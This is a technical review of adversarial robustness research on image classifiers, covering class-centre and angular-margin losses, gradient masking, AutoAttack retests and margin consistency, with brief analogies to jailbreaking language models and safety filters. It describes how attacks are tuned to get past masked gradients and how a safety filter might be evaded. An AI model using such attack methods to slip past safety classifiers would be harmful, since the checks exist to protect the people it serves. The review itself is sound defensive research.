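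But the loss has no term that limits λ, so a network can lower the loss by stretching distances, as in the earlier toy examples. With two centres at −1 and +1 and an example on its own centre, the loss is −4. Doubling every representation and centre lowers the loss to −8 but also doubles λ, so the network is no harder to attack.

Mustafa and colleagues tested the network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, which repeatedly alters the image in the direction that most increases the network's loss while staying within the budget. With a budget of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or almost 8/255, an ordinary network kept 0.01% accuracy and theirs kept 27.2%. Applying their loss only at the last of the three depths gave 13.6%. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed at about 90%.

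### Fixed class centres

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, choose the centres before training and never move them. The centres are all 10 units from the origin and point in directions as far apart as possible. The loss is half the squared distance from a representation z to the centre μ of its class:

½‖z − μ_y‖².

With ten classes, the directions are 96.4 degrees apart and any two centres are 14.9 units apart, so an example on its own centre has a feature margin of about 7.5. Pang and colleagues contrast their loss with angular margin losses, which create a gap mainly by making each class compact and don't explicitly force the class directions apart. Their loss does both, so they expect it to produce larger margins. This makes it a demanding test of whether spreading classes apart is enough.

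Earlier work had shown that training a robust classifier can require many more examples than training an accurate one. Pang and colleagues couldn't add images, so they tried to improve robustness by packing the representations of the existing ones more densely. They prove that the density of examples rises steeply as their loss falls. Ordinary softmax training, by contrast, can keep lowering its loss by moving examples further out, where they are sparse.

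It is doubtful that dense representations lead to robust learning, because robust learning needs information about more inputs, and packing the same images closer together does not add any.

The reported results were still good. With a budget of 8/255, a 110-layer network kept 31.4% accuracy under PGD. Ordinary training kept 2.0% to 3.0% under some attacks and budgets, and no more than 1% under the rest. A 32-layer version kept 24.8%, or 18.4% if the centres pointed in random directions. Another loss, which used the widest-angle centres but retained the softmax, gave 9.7%.

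### The AutoAttack retest

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new defence:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress slows, and resumes from the best point found so far.
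- **APGD with a score ratio** uses the same search with a different objective and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary.
- **Square Attack** makes random changes and keeps the ones that help. It needs only the network's scores, not its gradients.

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the attacks on 49 published models that have no random components. They found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of the models, and the gap was more than ten percentage points for 13. The table shows four of these models, all tested on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

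| | Learned centres (Mustafa) | Fixed centres (Pang) | Fixed centres with adversarial training | Standard adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 89.16 | 93.52 | 80.89 | 87.14 |
| Reported under attack | 32.32 | 31.4 | 55.0 | 47.04 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 8.16 | 89.48 | 57.07 | 44.75 |
| APGD, score ratio | 1.13 | 0.00 | 43.50 | 44.28 |
| FAB | 0.71 | 0.00 | 44.06 | 44.75 |
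| Square Attack | 33.91 | 35.82 | 49.73 | 53.10 |
| All four | 0.28 | 0.00 | 43.48 | 44.04 |

Croce and Hein explain in their appendix that one of the two Pang models had adversarial training and the other did not. They describe the Mustafa model only as a publicly available 110-layer network and don't mention adversarial training, so it probably had none. Mustafa and colleagues' code page lists a network trained with their loss that scores 89.55% on unaltered images and 31.10% under PGD, close to the retested model's figures. The page provides separate scripts for adversarial training. The adversarially trained versions in their paper scored above 91% on unaltered images and at least 42.5% under PGD.

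### Gradient masking

In the table, the cross-entropy attack left the network with fixed centres at 89.48% accuracy, even though it had full knowledge of the network. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered accuracy much further. The network showed gradient masking, in which a defence looks strong because it deprives the attack of useful gradients, although adversarial inputs still exist.

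The wide separation itself can cause this. The cross-entropy gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the class scores. The weight for a wrong class is the probability the network gives it, and the weight for the right class is its probability minus 1. When the network is nearly certain of the right class, all the weights are close to zero.

Suppose each class's score is minus the squared distance from the example to that class's centre. An example at the centre of its own class then scores 0 for that class and about −222 for every other class. The softmax turns −222 into a probability of roughly 10⁻⁹⁶, which the usual number format rounds to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, so the attack has no direction to move in. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes this pattern in Pang and colleagues' defence, with the top score near 0 and the others near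 −200.

Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on another network, built by Atzmon and colleagues. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and a cross-entropy attack lowered accuracy only from 81.3% to 78.9%, although the full AutoAttack set lowered it to 40.2%. Dividing all the network's scores by 10, 100 or 1,000 brought the gradients back and made the same kind of attack much more effective. The division doesn't change which score is highest, so the network makes the same decisions and has the same adversarial inputs.

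The score ratio in the second APGD attack avoids the problem. In its basic form, the attack tries to increase

−(score of the right class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

With scores of 0, −200 and −210, this ratio is −200/210. Dividing every score by 10 gives −20/21, which is the same number, so large gaps between scores no longer keep an attack from finding the direction to the decision boundary.

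An angular margin loss could mask gradients too. With two opposite class directions and a scale of 64, an example exactly on its class direction gets scores of 64 and −64. The wrong class then has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶, which also rounds to zero. A small scale makes this much less likely, since a scale of 10 limits the gap between scores to 20.

### An adaptive attack with the wrong objective

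Pang and colleagues knew about gradient masking and designed adaptive attacks to rule it out. Their PGD attack replaced the cross-entropy loss with one that pushed each representation away from its own class centre. That avoids the vanishing gradient but doesn't necessarily move the representation towards another class. If two centres lie at −10 and +10, moving a representation from 10 to 15 takes it away from both its centre and the boundary.

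In their appendix, Pang and colleagues also give an objective that moves the representation towards the nearest rival class and away from its own. They recommend it for causing errors, but used it only in their C&W attacks. Croce and Hein ran PGD with an essentially equivalent objective, the highest score for a wrong class minus the score for the right class. With the same step size as Pang and colleagues, it left 0.54% accuracy instead of 31.4%. Croce and Hein used 100 steps rather than 50, but Pang and colleagues had found that extra steps made little difference to their own attack. The objective therefore probably explains most of the drop.

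The C&W results were an early sign of the weakness. On the 32-layer network, successful attacks changed the image by an average length of 0.17, compared with 0.07 for ordinary training and at least 0.63 for standard adversarial training. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reports an independent adaptive attack that reduced the defence's accuracy to below 0.5%.

### Checks that missed the problem

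Mustafa and colleagues checked for gradient masking in three ways. They found that multi-step attacks were stronger than single-step ones, that white-box attacks were stronger than black-box ones, and that accuracy fell to zero as the attack budget grew. They also ran an adaptive attack on their combined loss, which lowered accuracy only from 27.2% to 27.1%. The defence passed all of these checks but failed the retest.

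A poor search seems to explain much of this. Their PGD attack took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, while Croce and Hein's used 100 steps and five restarts. It reduced accuracy to 17.0% with steps of the same size, and to 4.4% with steps of twice the budget. Attacks can rank in the expected order even if all of them are far too weak.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose testing an attack before trusting its results. For each test image, they make many randomly altered copies, some well within the budget and some at its limit. They keep the defended network up to its representations and replace the last layer with one that separates the two groups. The copies at the limit are adversarial inputs by construction, so a competent attack starting from the original image should find one. If the attack fails this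 test too often, its failure against the original defence is little evidence that the defence is robust.

This test flagged the original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences, including both of these. Zimmermann and colleagues also point out that the attacks that broke Mustafa and colleagues' network came from AutoAttack and weren't adapted to that network. They broke it even though they weren't particularly good attacks on it by this test.

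The same caution applies, by analogy, to language models. If safety training makes a model assign almost all probability to refusing, a gradient-based search for jailbreaks may stall for the same reason. Researchers would then need to check a low attack success rate using searches with other objectives or attacks that don't use gradients.

### Fixed centres with adversarial training

The third model in the table combines fixed centres with adversarial training and kept 43.48% accuracy. Standard adversarial training kept 44.04%, so the fixed centres brought no visible benefit. The comparison isn't controlled, because the standard model uses a much wider network, with 34 layers instead of 32. Croce and Hein note that larger networks weren't always more robust in their tests. A small 18-layer network with a fast form of adversarial training and no special centres kept 43.21%.

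Pang and colleagues compared the two losses on the same 32-layer architecture. Under their own attack, adversarially trained networks kept 55.0% accuracy with fixed centres and 53.9% without. With a budget of 16/255 and a different version of adversarial training, the advantage of fixed centres was much larger, at 45.1% against 16.0%. Croce and Hein didn't retest that budget, and both comparisons used the attack objective that had failed badly on the network without adversarial training.

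Fixed centres seem to have made the network look more robust than it was. AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy by 11.5 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for standard adversarial training. Accuracy was also 13.6 points higher under the cross-entropy attack than under the score-ratio attack, whereas on the standard model the two differed by less than half a point.

### How far the failures generalise

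The retest proves that a network trained to make its classes compact and widely spaced can classify 93.5% of new images correctly and still have an adversarial input within 8/255 of every one of them. The attacks found those inputs, so this result needs no statistical caveat. The network with learned centres must also have violated the condition that different classes stay more than 2λ apart, since an attacker could cross the boundary from nearly every image.

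This evidence comes from only two trained networks, and neither retest measured their feature margins on new images. An accuracy of zero at one budget also doesn't show that spreading the classes had no effect. The larger average change in the C&W attack suggests that spreading them may have increased the input margin slightly, though too little to matter at 8/255. The evidence doesn't apply to methods that also limit the Lipschitz constant, because neither defence did so.

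Pang and colleagues' loss did help against unoptimised changes. With random noise added to the images, the 32-layer network classified 69.3% of them correctly, compared with 52.0% after ordinary training. Gradient masking can't affect noise tests, so this improvement is probably real, though it is only an average.

Attacks that don't use gradients were also less successful. Square Attack left about a third of the images correctly classified on both networks, but that protection depends on how many tries the attacker makes. When Pang and colleagues gave another gradient-free attack 64 times as many samples per step, accuracy on their 32-layer network fell from 57% to 37%.

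### Related and later defences

A related defence assigns each class a code word and classifies an image by the code word that best matches the network's output. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reports that an adaptive attack reduced the defence's accuracy from 57% to below 5%. The most robust models in Croce and Hein's tests all used some form of adversarial training.

*Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) describes a method that pulls examples towards their own class centre and pushes them away from the others, training on adversarial inputs as well as ordinary ones. The paper reports higher accuracy on unaltered images than leading methods and competitive robustness. Because the method includes adversarial training, these results can't show that its robustness comes from spreading the classes apart.

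## Angular margins combined with adversarial training

An angular margin loss is the same for the earlier gentle and steep toy networks, because both put the harmful input, +1, at 90 degrees. Adversarial training reveals the difference between them by computing the loss at perturbed inputs. Suppose an attacker moves the harmful input to 0.9. The gentle network, with its boundary at 0, puts the moved input at 81 degrees, still close to its class direction. The steep network, with its boundary at 0.99, puts it at −90 degrees, exactly on the benign direction, and the loss becomes very large.

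Adversarial training already improves robustness without any angular margin, so the question is whether the margin adds anything.

### Hypersphere embedding

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), several of whom had worked on the fixed-centre defence, added the CosFace loss to adversarial training in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*. They call the method hypersphere embedding because representations of equal length lie on a sphere. It combines three operations: normalising the representations (feature normalisation), normalising the class weight vectors (weight normalisation) and adding the margin. For CIFAR-10 they used a scale of 15 and a margin of 0.2. In each training step, PGD alters the images in ten small steps within a budget of 8/255, using the normalised scores without the margin. Training then updates the network's weights to lower the margin loss on the altered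 images.

This version extends PGD-AT, the standard form of adversarial training. Pang and colleagues also added the three operations to TRADES, which combines a classification loss on the unaltered image with a penalty for any difference between the predictions for the altered and unaltered images. The margin appears only in the classification loss. TRADES with a margin resembles Wu and Yu's method, since one term widens the feature margin and the other limits how much an attack can change the output.

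### The reasons for each part

Feature normalisation should make the training attacks more efficient. With two classes, the correct class's score exceeds the other's by ‖W₀ − W₁‖ × ‖z‖ × cos θ, where z is the representation and θ is its angle to W₀ − W₁. Only cos θ can change the sign of this difference, so any part of the perturbation that only shortens z is wasted. Pang and colleagues tested this on a network with ordinary training, where two PGD steps reduced accuracy to 50.37%, or to 33.75% when the attack normalised the representation.

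Normalisation should also give hard examples, which are mostly the adversarial ones, more influence on the updates. Without it, training can keep lowering the loss on easy images by lengthening their representations. A cosine can't exceed 1, so a well-aligned image soon contributes little once the lengths are fixed.

Attacks that accept any wrong answer make a classifier mistake a dog for a cat far more often than for a plane. As a result, the weight vectors of easily confused classes keep changing in length as well as direction. Weight normalisation fixes the lengths, so the model learns only the directions. It also stops a class with many more examples from acquiring a much longer weight vector. That could help a safety classifier trained mostly on benign prompts, although Pang and colleagues tested only images.

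Their argument for the margin is the shortest. They expect it to widen the angles between classes and compare its role to that of an SVM's margin. But this margin is in feature space, so the comparison holds only if the rest of the training limits how far small input changes can rotate a representation.

### Results under different attacks

The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images classified correctly under attack by networks trained using PGD-AT with and without hypersphere embedding. Both networks are Wide ResNets with 34 layers and ten times the standard width, and they classify 86.75% and 86.19% of unaltered images correctly.

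| Attack | PGD-AT | With hypersphere embedding |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 53.97 | 59.36 |
| PGD, 20 steps, using the network's own training loss | 53.97 | 55.25 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 51.63 | 57.59 |
| PGD, 500 steps, using the network's own training loss | 51.63 | 52.54 |
| FAB | 51.23 | 54.45 |
| SPSA, a gradient-free attack, 80 steps | 65.67 | 65.97 |

PGD-AT has the same figure in both rows of each pair because the standard attack already uses its training loss. For the other network, the adaptive attack removes most of the apparent gain, reducing it from 5.4 points to 1.3 with 20 steps and from 6.0 to 0.9 with 500. Pang and colleagues ran this test to rule out gradient masking, and they note that their network still performed better.

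The scale probably explains the difference. The standard attack uses the network's predictions, which the paper computes from cosines with an effective scale of 1. Suppose a picture of a dog has a cosine of 0.8 with the dog direction, 0.5 with cat and 0 with each of the other eight classes. At a scale of 1, cat gets only 17% of the weight the gradient gives to wrong classes, so the attack mostly pushes the picture towards eight classes it is unlikely to reach. At a scale of 15, cat gets 99.6% of that weight.

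The margin can't be responsible, because it doesn't change PGD's steps. Lowering the correct class's score multiplies the weights of all the wrong classes by the same factor, and PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry. The attacks that Pang and colleagues used during training also lacked the scale, so the network learned to resist less focused attacks.

On ImageNet, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained with a fast form of adversarial training rose from 31.39% to 39.85% under 50-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 4/255. This is the paper's most impressive gain, but it was measured under the standard attack, and the paper reports results for adaptive attacks only on CIFAR-10.

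### AutoAttack on matching architectures

Pang and colleagues also ran AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that broke the fixed-centre defence, on newly trained networks. Accuracy under attack was 53.16% for the 34-layer network and 53.74% for a version twice as wide. They didn't run AutoAttack on the same networks without hypersphere embedding, so that comparison has to come from other work.

The closest match in Croce and Hein's tests is a network by Rice, Wong and Kolter, which has the same wide architecture and ordinary adversarial training. It kept 53.42% accuracy under attack, a difference of 0.32 points, or 32 images out of 10,000. The network without angular margins was slightly more accurate on unaltered images, at 85.34% against 85.14%. Two separately trained networks can easily differ by this much for reasons unrelated to angular margins.

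The narrower network scores nine points higher than the standard adversarially trained model of the same architecture in Croce and Hein's table, which kept 44.04% accuracy under attack. The angular margin may not explain that gain, because the standard model dates from 2018 and later researchers got much better results from the same architecture without an angular margin.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-Based Regularizations* (Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues, 2023) gives a more direct comparison on the narrower architecture. The last row is the paper's method, Angular-AT.

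| Training | PGD, 500 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 51.83 | 51.80 |
| PGD-AT with hypersphere embedding | 57.49 | 51.65 |
| TRADES | 54.84 | 53.06 |
| TRADES with hypersphere embedding | 60.31 | 52.11 |
| Angular-AT | 63.28 | 52.69 |

Hypersphere embedding raised accuracy under PGD by more than five points in both cases but lowered it slightly under AutoAttack. The same happened on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where AutoAttack accuracy fell from 23.89% to 23.55% for PGD-AT and from 24.65% to 24.10% for TRADES. Some baseline figures are identical to those Pang and colleagues published, so a table row may combine results from different networks. Even so, none of the four comparisons shows a benefit under AutoAttack, the stronger test.

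Adversarially trained face models gave a similarly mixed result, with ArcFace making impersonation slightly harder and dodging slightly easier.

### Normalisation and the margin

Pang and colleagues also tested the parts separately. These results all come from the standard 20-step attack, so they show which parts produced the gain in that test but not which made the network more robust.

| Parts used | PGD-AT | TRADES |
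|---|---|---|
| None | 53.97 | 56.48 |
| Feature normalisation only | 54.46 | not reported |
| Weight normalisation only | 53.93 | not reported |
| Both normalisations | 58.95 | 60.35 |
| Both normalisations and a margin of 0.2 | 59.36 | 62.02 |

Normalising only the representations or only the weights has almost no effect, but normalising both accounts for 5.0 of the 5.4 points gained by PGD-AT. This fits the explanation above, because the scores become cosines only when both have length 1. The margin adds 0.4 points to PGD-AT and 1.7 to TRADES.

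A larger margin doesn't keep helping. For TRADES with a scale of 15, the results were:

| Margin | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.53 | 60.35 |
| 0.1 | 85.00 | 61.13 |
| 0.2 | 84.88 | 62.02 |
| 0.3 | 82.99 | 61.54 |
| 0.4 | 78.05 | 58.05 |
| 0.5 | 74.71 | 56.27 |

Pang and colleagues describe these settings as different trade-offs between accuracy and robustness, but above 0.2 both fall. At 0.5, the network is slightly less robust than plain TRADES and almost ten points less accurate on unaltered images.

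Ten classes leave ample room for a margin of 0.5, so their geometry doesn't force this decline. If the class directions are as far apart as possible, an example on its own class direction has a cosine of 1 with that direction and −1/9 with each of the others, a difference of 1.11. The decline more likely comes from the images, since some pictures of cats and dogs are hard to separate by 0.5 while keeping the predictions stable under attack.

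The scale matters even more. With the margin fixed at 0.2, accuracy under PGD rose from 50.33% at a scale of 1 to 62.02% at 15, then fell to 57.51% at 20. Accuracy on unaltered images fell steadily, from 89.34% to 77.67%.

Pang and colleagues also tried replacing the cosine with minus the angle. A cosine changes most quickly near 90 degrees, so an adversarial image at 150 degrees has half as much influence on the update as one at 90. Using the angle itself removes this imbalance. The change made little difference to accuracy under 20-step PGD, which rose from 59.36% to 59.90% for PGD-AT and fell from 62.02% to 61.83% for TRADES.

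### Penalties on the angles themselves

Fakorede and colleagues argue that existing methods make poor use of the information in the angles. They set the margin to zero and add two penalties instead. The compactness penalty is the squared angle between an adversarial image's representation and the direction of its correct class. The separation penalty is the largest cosine between a class's direction and any other class's direction, averaged over all classes, so lowering it pushes neighbouring classes apart.

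| Loss | PGD, 500 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised adversarial training | 62.34 | 50.97 |
| With the separation penalty | 63.37 | 51.15 |
| With the compactness penalty | 61.52 | 53.10 |
| With both | 63.28 | 52.69 |

These results are averages over four training runs, with standard deviations of 0.14 to 0.28 points under AutoAttack. The penalty that spreads the classes apart added 0.18 points, which is within that variation. The penalty that keeps adversarial representations close to their own class added 2.1 points but lowered accuracy under PGD, so a researcher who tested only with PGD would have chosen the wrong penalty.

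The separation penalty could not have helped much, because random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually close to 90 degrees apart, and ten directions can't all be more than 96.4 degrees apart. With two classes, the angle can increase from 90 degrees to 180, so this result is less informative about training a model to separate harmful from benign prompts. The compactness penalty is more relevant to that task. It acts on inputs that an attack has just altered, and the equivalent for a language model would be to generate new jailbreaks throughout training and pull their representations back towards the harmful class.

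The full method isn't clearly better than plain TRADES. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.69% on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.06% for TRADES, and 25.32% on CIFAR-100, compared with 24.65%. It was more accurate than TRADES on unaltered images on both datasets.

### Triplet losses on adversarial images

A triplet loss can also include altered images. Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, started from the observation that an attack shifts an image's representation towards the wrong class. They added a triplet loss to adversarial training to pull it back. Pang and colleagues give its form as

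max(0, D(x*, p) − D(x*, n) + α),

where x* is an adversarial image, p is an unaltered image of the same class, and n is an unaltered image of another class. D is 1 minus the cosine between two representations, and α is the margin. If x* has a cosine of 0.6 with p and 0.5 with n, the distances are 0.4 and 0.5. With α = 0.2, the loss is 0.1, even though x* is already closer to its own class.

To save computation, Mao and colleagues alter only one image per triplet and leave the triplet term out of the attack. The attack is therefore designed to change the classification, not to maximize the triplet loss.

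In Croce and Hein's tests, the triplet network kept 47.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the standard adversarially trained network with the same architecture kept 44.04%. These results are 2.6 and 3.0 points below the accuracies previously reported for the two networks. Because the drops are similar, the triplet network showed no special sign of gradient masking.

This is the best result so far for a loss that separates representations, but the baseline is weak. In Fakorede and colleagues' table, PGD-AT on the same architecture kept 51.80% with no triplet loss. Better training settings can therefore produce a larger gain than the triplet loss did, and Croce and Hein's comparison can't show whether the triplet loss would still help with those settings.

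### Maximising the input margin directly

All these methods widen a feature margin and rely on adversarial training to connect it to the input. A more direct approach is to maximise the input margin itself. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, describe several versions. A method by Elsayed and colleagues estimates the input margin as

(score of the correct class − score of a rival class) / (size of the gradient of that difference).

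The slope's size is measured in the dual norm, so for a linear classifier, dividing the score difference by this size gives the exact distance to the boundary. In a deep network the slope changes from place to place, so the result is only an estimate. Working out how each weight affects the slope takes a lot of computation, so the method treats the slope as fixed during each update. Training can then increase the score difference but gets no direct signal to flatten the network, so the earlier problem of raising the score difference without increasing the distance partly returns.

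MMA, by Ding and colleagues, searches for the point nearest a training example where the network's decision changes and trains the network there, which pushes the boundary away from the example. Croce and Hein found that it kept 41.44% accuracy under AutoAttack, below the 47.18% its developers had reported. Its accuracy was 50.12% under the cross-entropy attack alone, so testing only with that attack would have overstated its robustness by almost 9 percentage points.

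MMA's network is much smaller than the standard adversarially trained one that kept 44.04%, so comparing those two figures isn't fair. In *DIGN*, Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026) trained MMA's small architecture with PGD-AT and got 48.96% under two of the four attacks, on 9,000 of the 10,000 test images. MMA kept at most 41.74% under the stronger of those two. The networks are years apart and their training settings differ, but directly maximising the margin didn't give MMA an advantage.

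*Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (2024) also found MMA accurate on unaltered images but much less accurate under AutoAttack. It suggests that MMA lacks a threshold for how far its adversarial examples should be from the boundary, so the model may train on mild examples that barely cross it.

DyART, a later method, finds nearby boundary points more accurately, gives the smallest margins the most weight, and ignores examples whose margin already exceeds a target. Brooks and colleagues explain that widening one example's margin can narrow another's, the same conflict Wu and Yu found between average and smallest margins. DyART reportedly outperformed MMA and TRADES, but its training also used 10 million synthetic images, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to the margin alone.

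### What the most robust classifiers use

By 2026 the best image classifiers were far ahead of all these methods. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench ranking, published between 2018 and 2024. Their average accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.44%, about the same as the 53.74% that Pang and colleagues had called state of the art without extra data in 2020. The best model reached 75.28% under AutoAttack and 93.6% on unaltered images. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on unaltered images, almost six points higher.

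Much of the progress came from scale. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74% using TRADES, larger Wide ResNets and 300 million synthetic images. They also averaged the network's weights over training and slightly softened the labels. They list no angular margin among their training settings.

The model that kept 75.28% comes from *MeanSparse* (2024), which takes a network that already has adversarial training and inserts an operation before each activation function. The operation replaces values close to a feature's average with the average itself. This blocks small variations that an attacker could exploit, but it doesn't push the classes apart.

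More scale probably won't make models fully robust. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. People would also score about 90% on the altered images, because some attacks change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits. They predict that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips available in 2024.

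In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) argues for classifying by Euclidean distance to class centres and treats cosine classifiers as little different from ordinary linear ones. In one experiment without adversarial training, a distance classifier stayed accurate under a gradient attack that defeated the usual kind of classifier. This is weak evidence, because the fixed-centre network also classified by distance and withstood one such attack, but another broke it completely. The boundary between two centres is also flat, so a distance classifier is a linear classifier with particular weights and constants. Wang's main method is a small module for networks that already have adversarial training. Its gradients are unreliable, so Wang designed a special set of attacks for it.

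The highest recent figure, 76.11%, comes from a randomised method with no angular margin. Ye and colleagues started with a small TRADES network that kept 46.99% accuracy under attack. They added random noise to every input, trained small extra components to handle the noise, and then added a blurring filter. They tested the result with two of AutoAttack's attacks, modified for randomised networks, and the figure isn't directly comparable with those on RobustBench. An attacker has to average gradients over many noise samples, and without the filter, accuracy fell as the attacker used more samples. When Ye and colleagues turned off the noise in the version without the filter, accuracy dropped to 37.38%, below that of the original network.

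## Whether feature margins predict robustness input by input

A feature margin could be useful even if widening it doesn't make a network robust. If the inputs closest to the boundary in representation space are also the easiest to attack, a safety filter could pass the distant prompts and send the close ones for a second check. Ngnawé and colleagues looked for this relationship in image classifiers and found it in nearly all the networks they tried, but all of those networks already had some form of adversarial training.

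### Margin consistency

They measure the feature margin by the score gap, the highest class score minus the second highest. The exact distance to the boundary is this gap divided by the size of the difference between the two classes' weights. That size hardly varied between pairs of classes, and using the exact distance instead changed the correlations below by at most 0.04.

A network is margin-consistent if, for any two inputs, the one with the smaller input margin also has the smaller score gap.

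An image is fragile if some change within the attacker's budget flips the decision. Ngnawé and colleagues prove that every budget has a score-gap cutoff separating fragile images from robust ones if and only if the model is margin consistent. If images rank in the same order by score gap as by input margin, the cutoff can be the score gap of the fragile image with the largest input margin. Every other fragile image has a gap no larger than that, and every robust image has a larger one.

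If two images rank in one order by input margin and the opposite order by score gap, then at some perturbation budget no score-gap cutoff separates the robust images from the fragile ones. Suppose image A has an input margin of 10/255 and a score gap of 1, while image B has an input margin of 6/255 and a score gap of 4. With a budget of 8/255, A is robust and B is fragile, but any cutoff high enough to flag B as fragile also flags A.

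### Results on 32 networks

Real networks are only partly consistent, so Ngnawé and colleagues measured how well the two margins agree using Kendall's tau. This is the share of pairs of inputs that have the same order under both margins, minus the share that have opposite orders. A tau of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.7 means 85% of pairs are in the same order.

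They estimated the input margins with FAB, an attack that searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, with no limit on the size of the change. They ran it on all 10,000 test images for each of 32 networks, 19 trained on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100. As a check, they calculated the share of images that were correctly classified and had an estimated margin above 8/255. This share differed from the robust accuracy under AutoAttack by an average of 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for CIFAR-100, so the estimates seem good enough for ranking.

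The last column of the table gives the share of robust images that a cutoff wrongly flags when it is set to catch 95% of the fragile ones, at a budget of 8/255.

| Networks | Kendall's tau | AUROC for finding fragile images | Robust images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of the 32 | 0.68 to 0.85 | 0.93 to 0.98 | 12% to 33% |
| DyART | 0.43 | 0.83 | 83% |
| MMA | 0.28 | 0.67 | 83% |

Five networks trained on ImageNet had tau values between 0.63 and 0.78 on 1,000 images. In most of the networks, the score gap was reliable enough that Ngnawé and colleagues could attack only 500 images to choose a cutoff, then use it to estimate robust accuracy on the full test set quite accurately, which saved a lot of computation.

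### The two exceptions

MMA and DyART are the two methods that train a network by explicitly maximising its input margins. Optimising a margin may make it a worse measure. One plausible reason is that DyART concentrates on the smallest margins and ignores those that already exceed a target. This could make the input margins more alike, and small errors would then change their order more often.

Two networks aren't enough to settle this, especially since they differ from the other 30 in more than their objective. Architecture alone doesn't explain the DyART result, though, because other networks with the same architecture had values between 0.73 and 0.78. A third network, apparently an MMA model trained for Euclidean distance judging by its label, had a tau of 0.66. That was the lowest of ten networks trained for Euclidean distance, but only slightly below the next lowest, at 0.69.

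The representations in the two exceptional networks contained more information about fragility than the score gap did. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small extra network to predict the input margin from the representation, using 5,000 training images whose margins they had estimated with attacks. Its predictions raised tau from 0.28 to 0.57 for MMA and from 0.43 to 0.62 for DyART. For DyART, the share of robust images wrongly flagged fell from 83% to 33%.

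An angular margin loss optimises the feature margin directly, so the worry that this margin may not predict robustness on individual inputs applies to it at least as much. The study included no networks from the papers on hypersphere embedding or Angular-AT, so the question is open even for images.

### A ranking within one network

Margin consistency compares inputs to the same network, so it doesn't imply that a network with larger feature margins is more robust than another. For example, the two versions of the earlier toy network, with multipliers of 1,000 and 2,000, are both perfectly margin-consistent. Their feature margins differ by a factor of two, but their input margins are the same.

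The real networks show the same thing. In one 18-layer network, catching 95% of the fragile images meant flagging every image with a score gap below 1.20. In another network of the same type, the cutoff was 11.04. An image with a gap of 5 would count as safe in the first network and fragile in the second. The second network was also less robust, with 36.9% robust accuracy against 51.1% for the first. Some of the difference in cutoffs may come from the scale of the scores. An angular loss would hold that scale constant, but doing so wouldn't limit how far the network stretches its inputs.

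Consistency also doesn't depend on how robust the network is. One CIFAR-100 network's score gaps ranked its test images well by robustness (a tau of 0.83), although only 19% of the images survived an attack.

### What the tests leave out

All these networks had some form of robust training. In an ordinary network, a small attack can cause almost any image to be misclassified, so knowing which images are slightly further from the boundary is of little use. Most language models with safety training are probably closer to ordinary networks, since human or automated attackers can usually find some wording that gets past the training.

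The tests also measured score gaps on natural, unaltered images. These gaps show whether an attack could succeed, but a deployed filter receives the image after the attacker has altered it. Ngnawé and colleagues also checked the altered images that FAB produced. In every network they examined, at least 99% of these images had score gaps below the cutoff, so the filter would have flagged them.

That result is weak evidence of how the filter would handle deliberate evasion, because FAB searches for the nearest point on the boundary and so ends up close to it. An adaptive attacker would continue until the gap on the wrong side was large. Ngnawé and colleagues leave specially crafted inputs to future research.

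### Why the two margins might agree

The Lipschitz inequality can't explain the agreement between input margins and feature margins. Suppose a network never increases distances, and two images have input margins of 1 and 2. Their feature margins can be at most 1 and 2, but they could be 0.9 and 0.3, which reverses the order. A Lipschitz bound only limits how large each feature margin can be, so the network can still compress some regions much more than others.

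Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that robust networks behave locally like an isometry, a map that preserves distances, up to a constant scaling factor. This only has to hold in the direction of the boundary for feature margins and input margins to rank images in the same order. For example, if moving an image straight to the boundary always moves its representation three times as far, every feature margin is three times the input margin.

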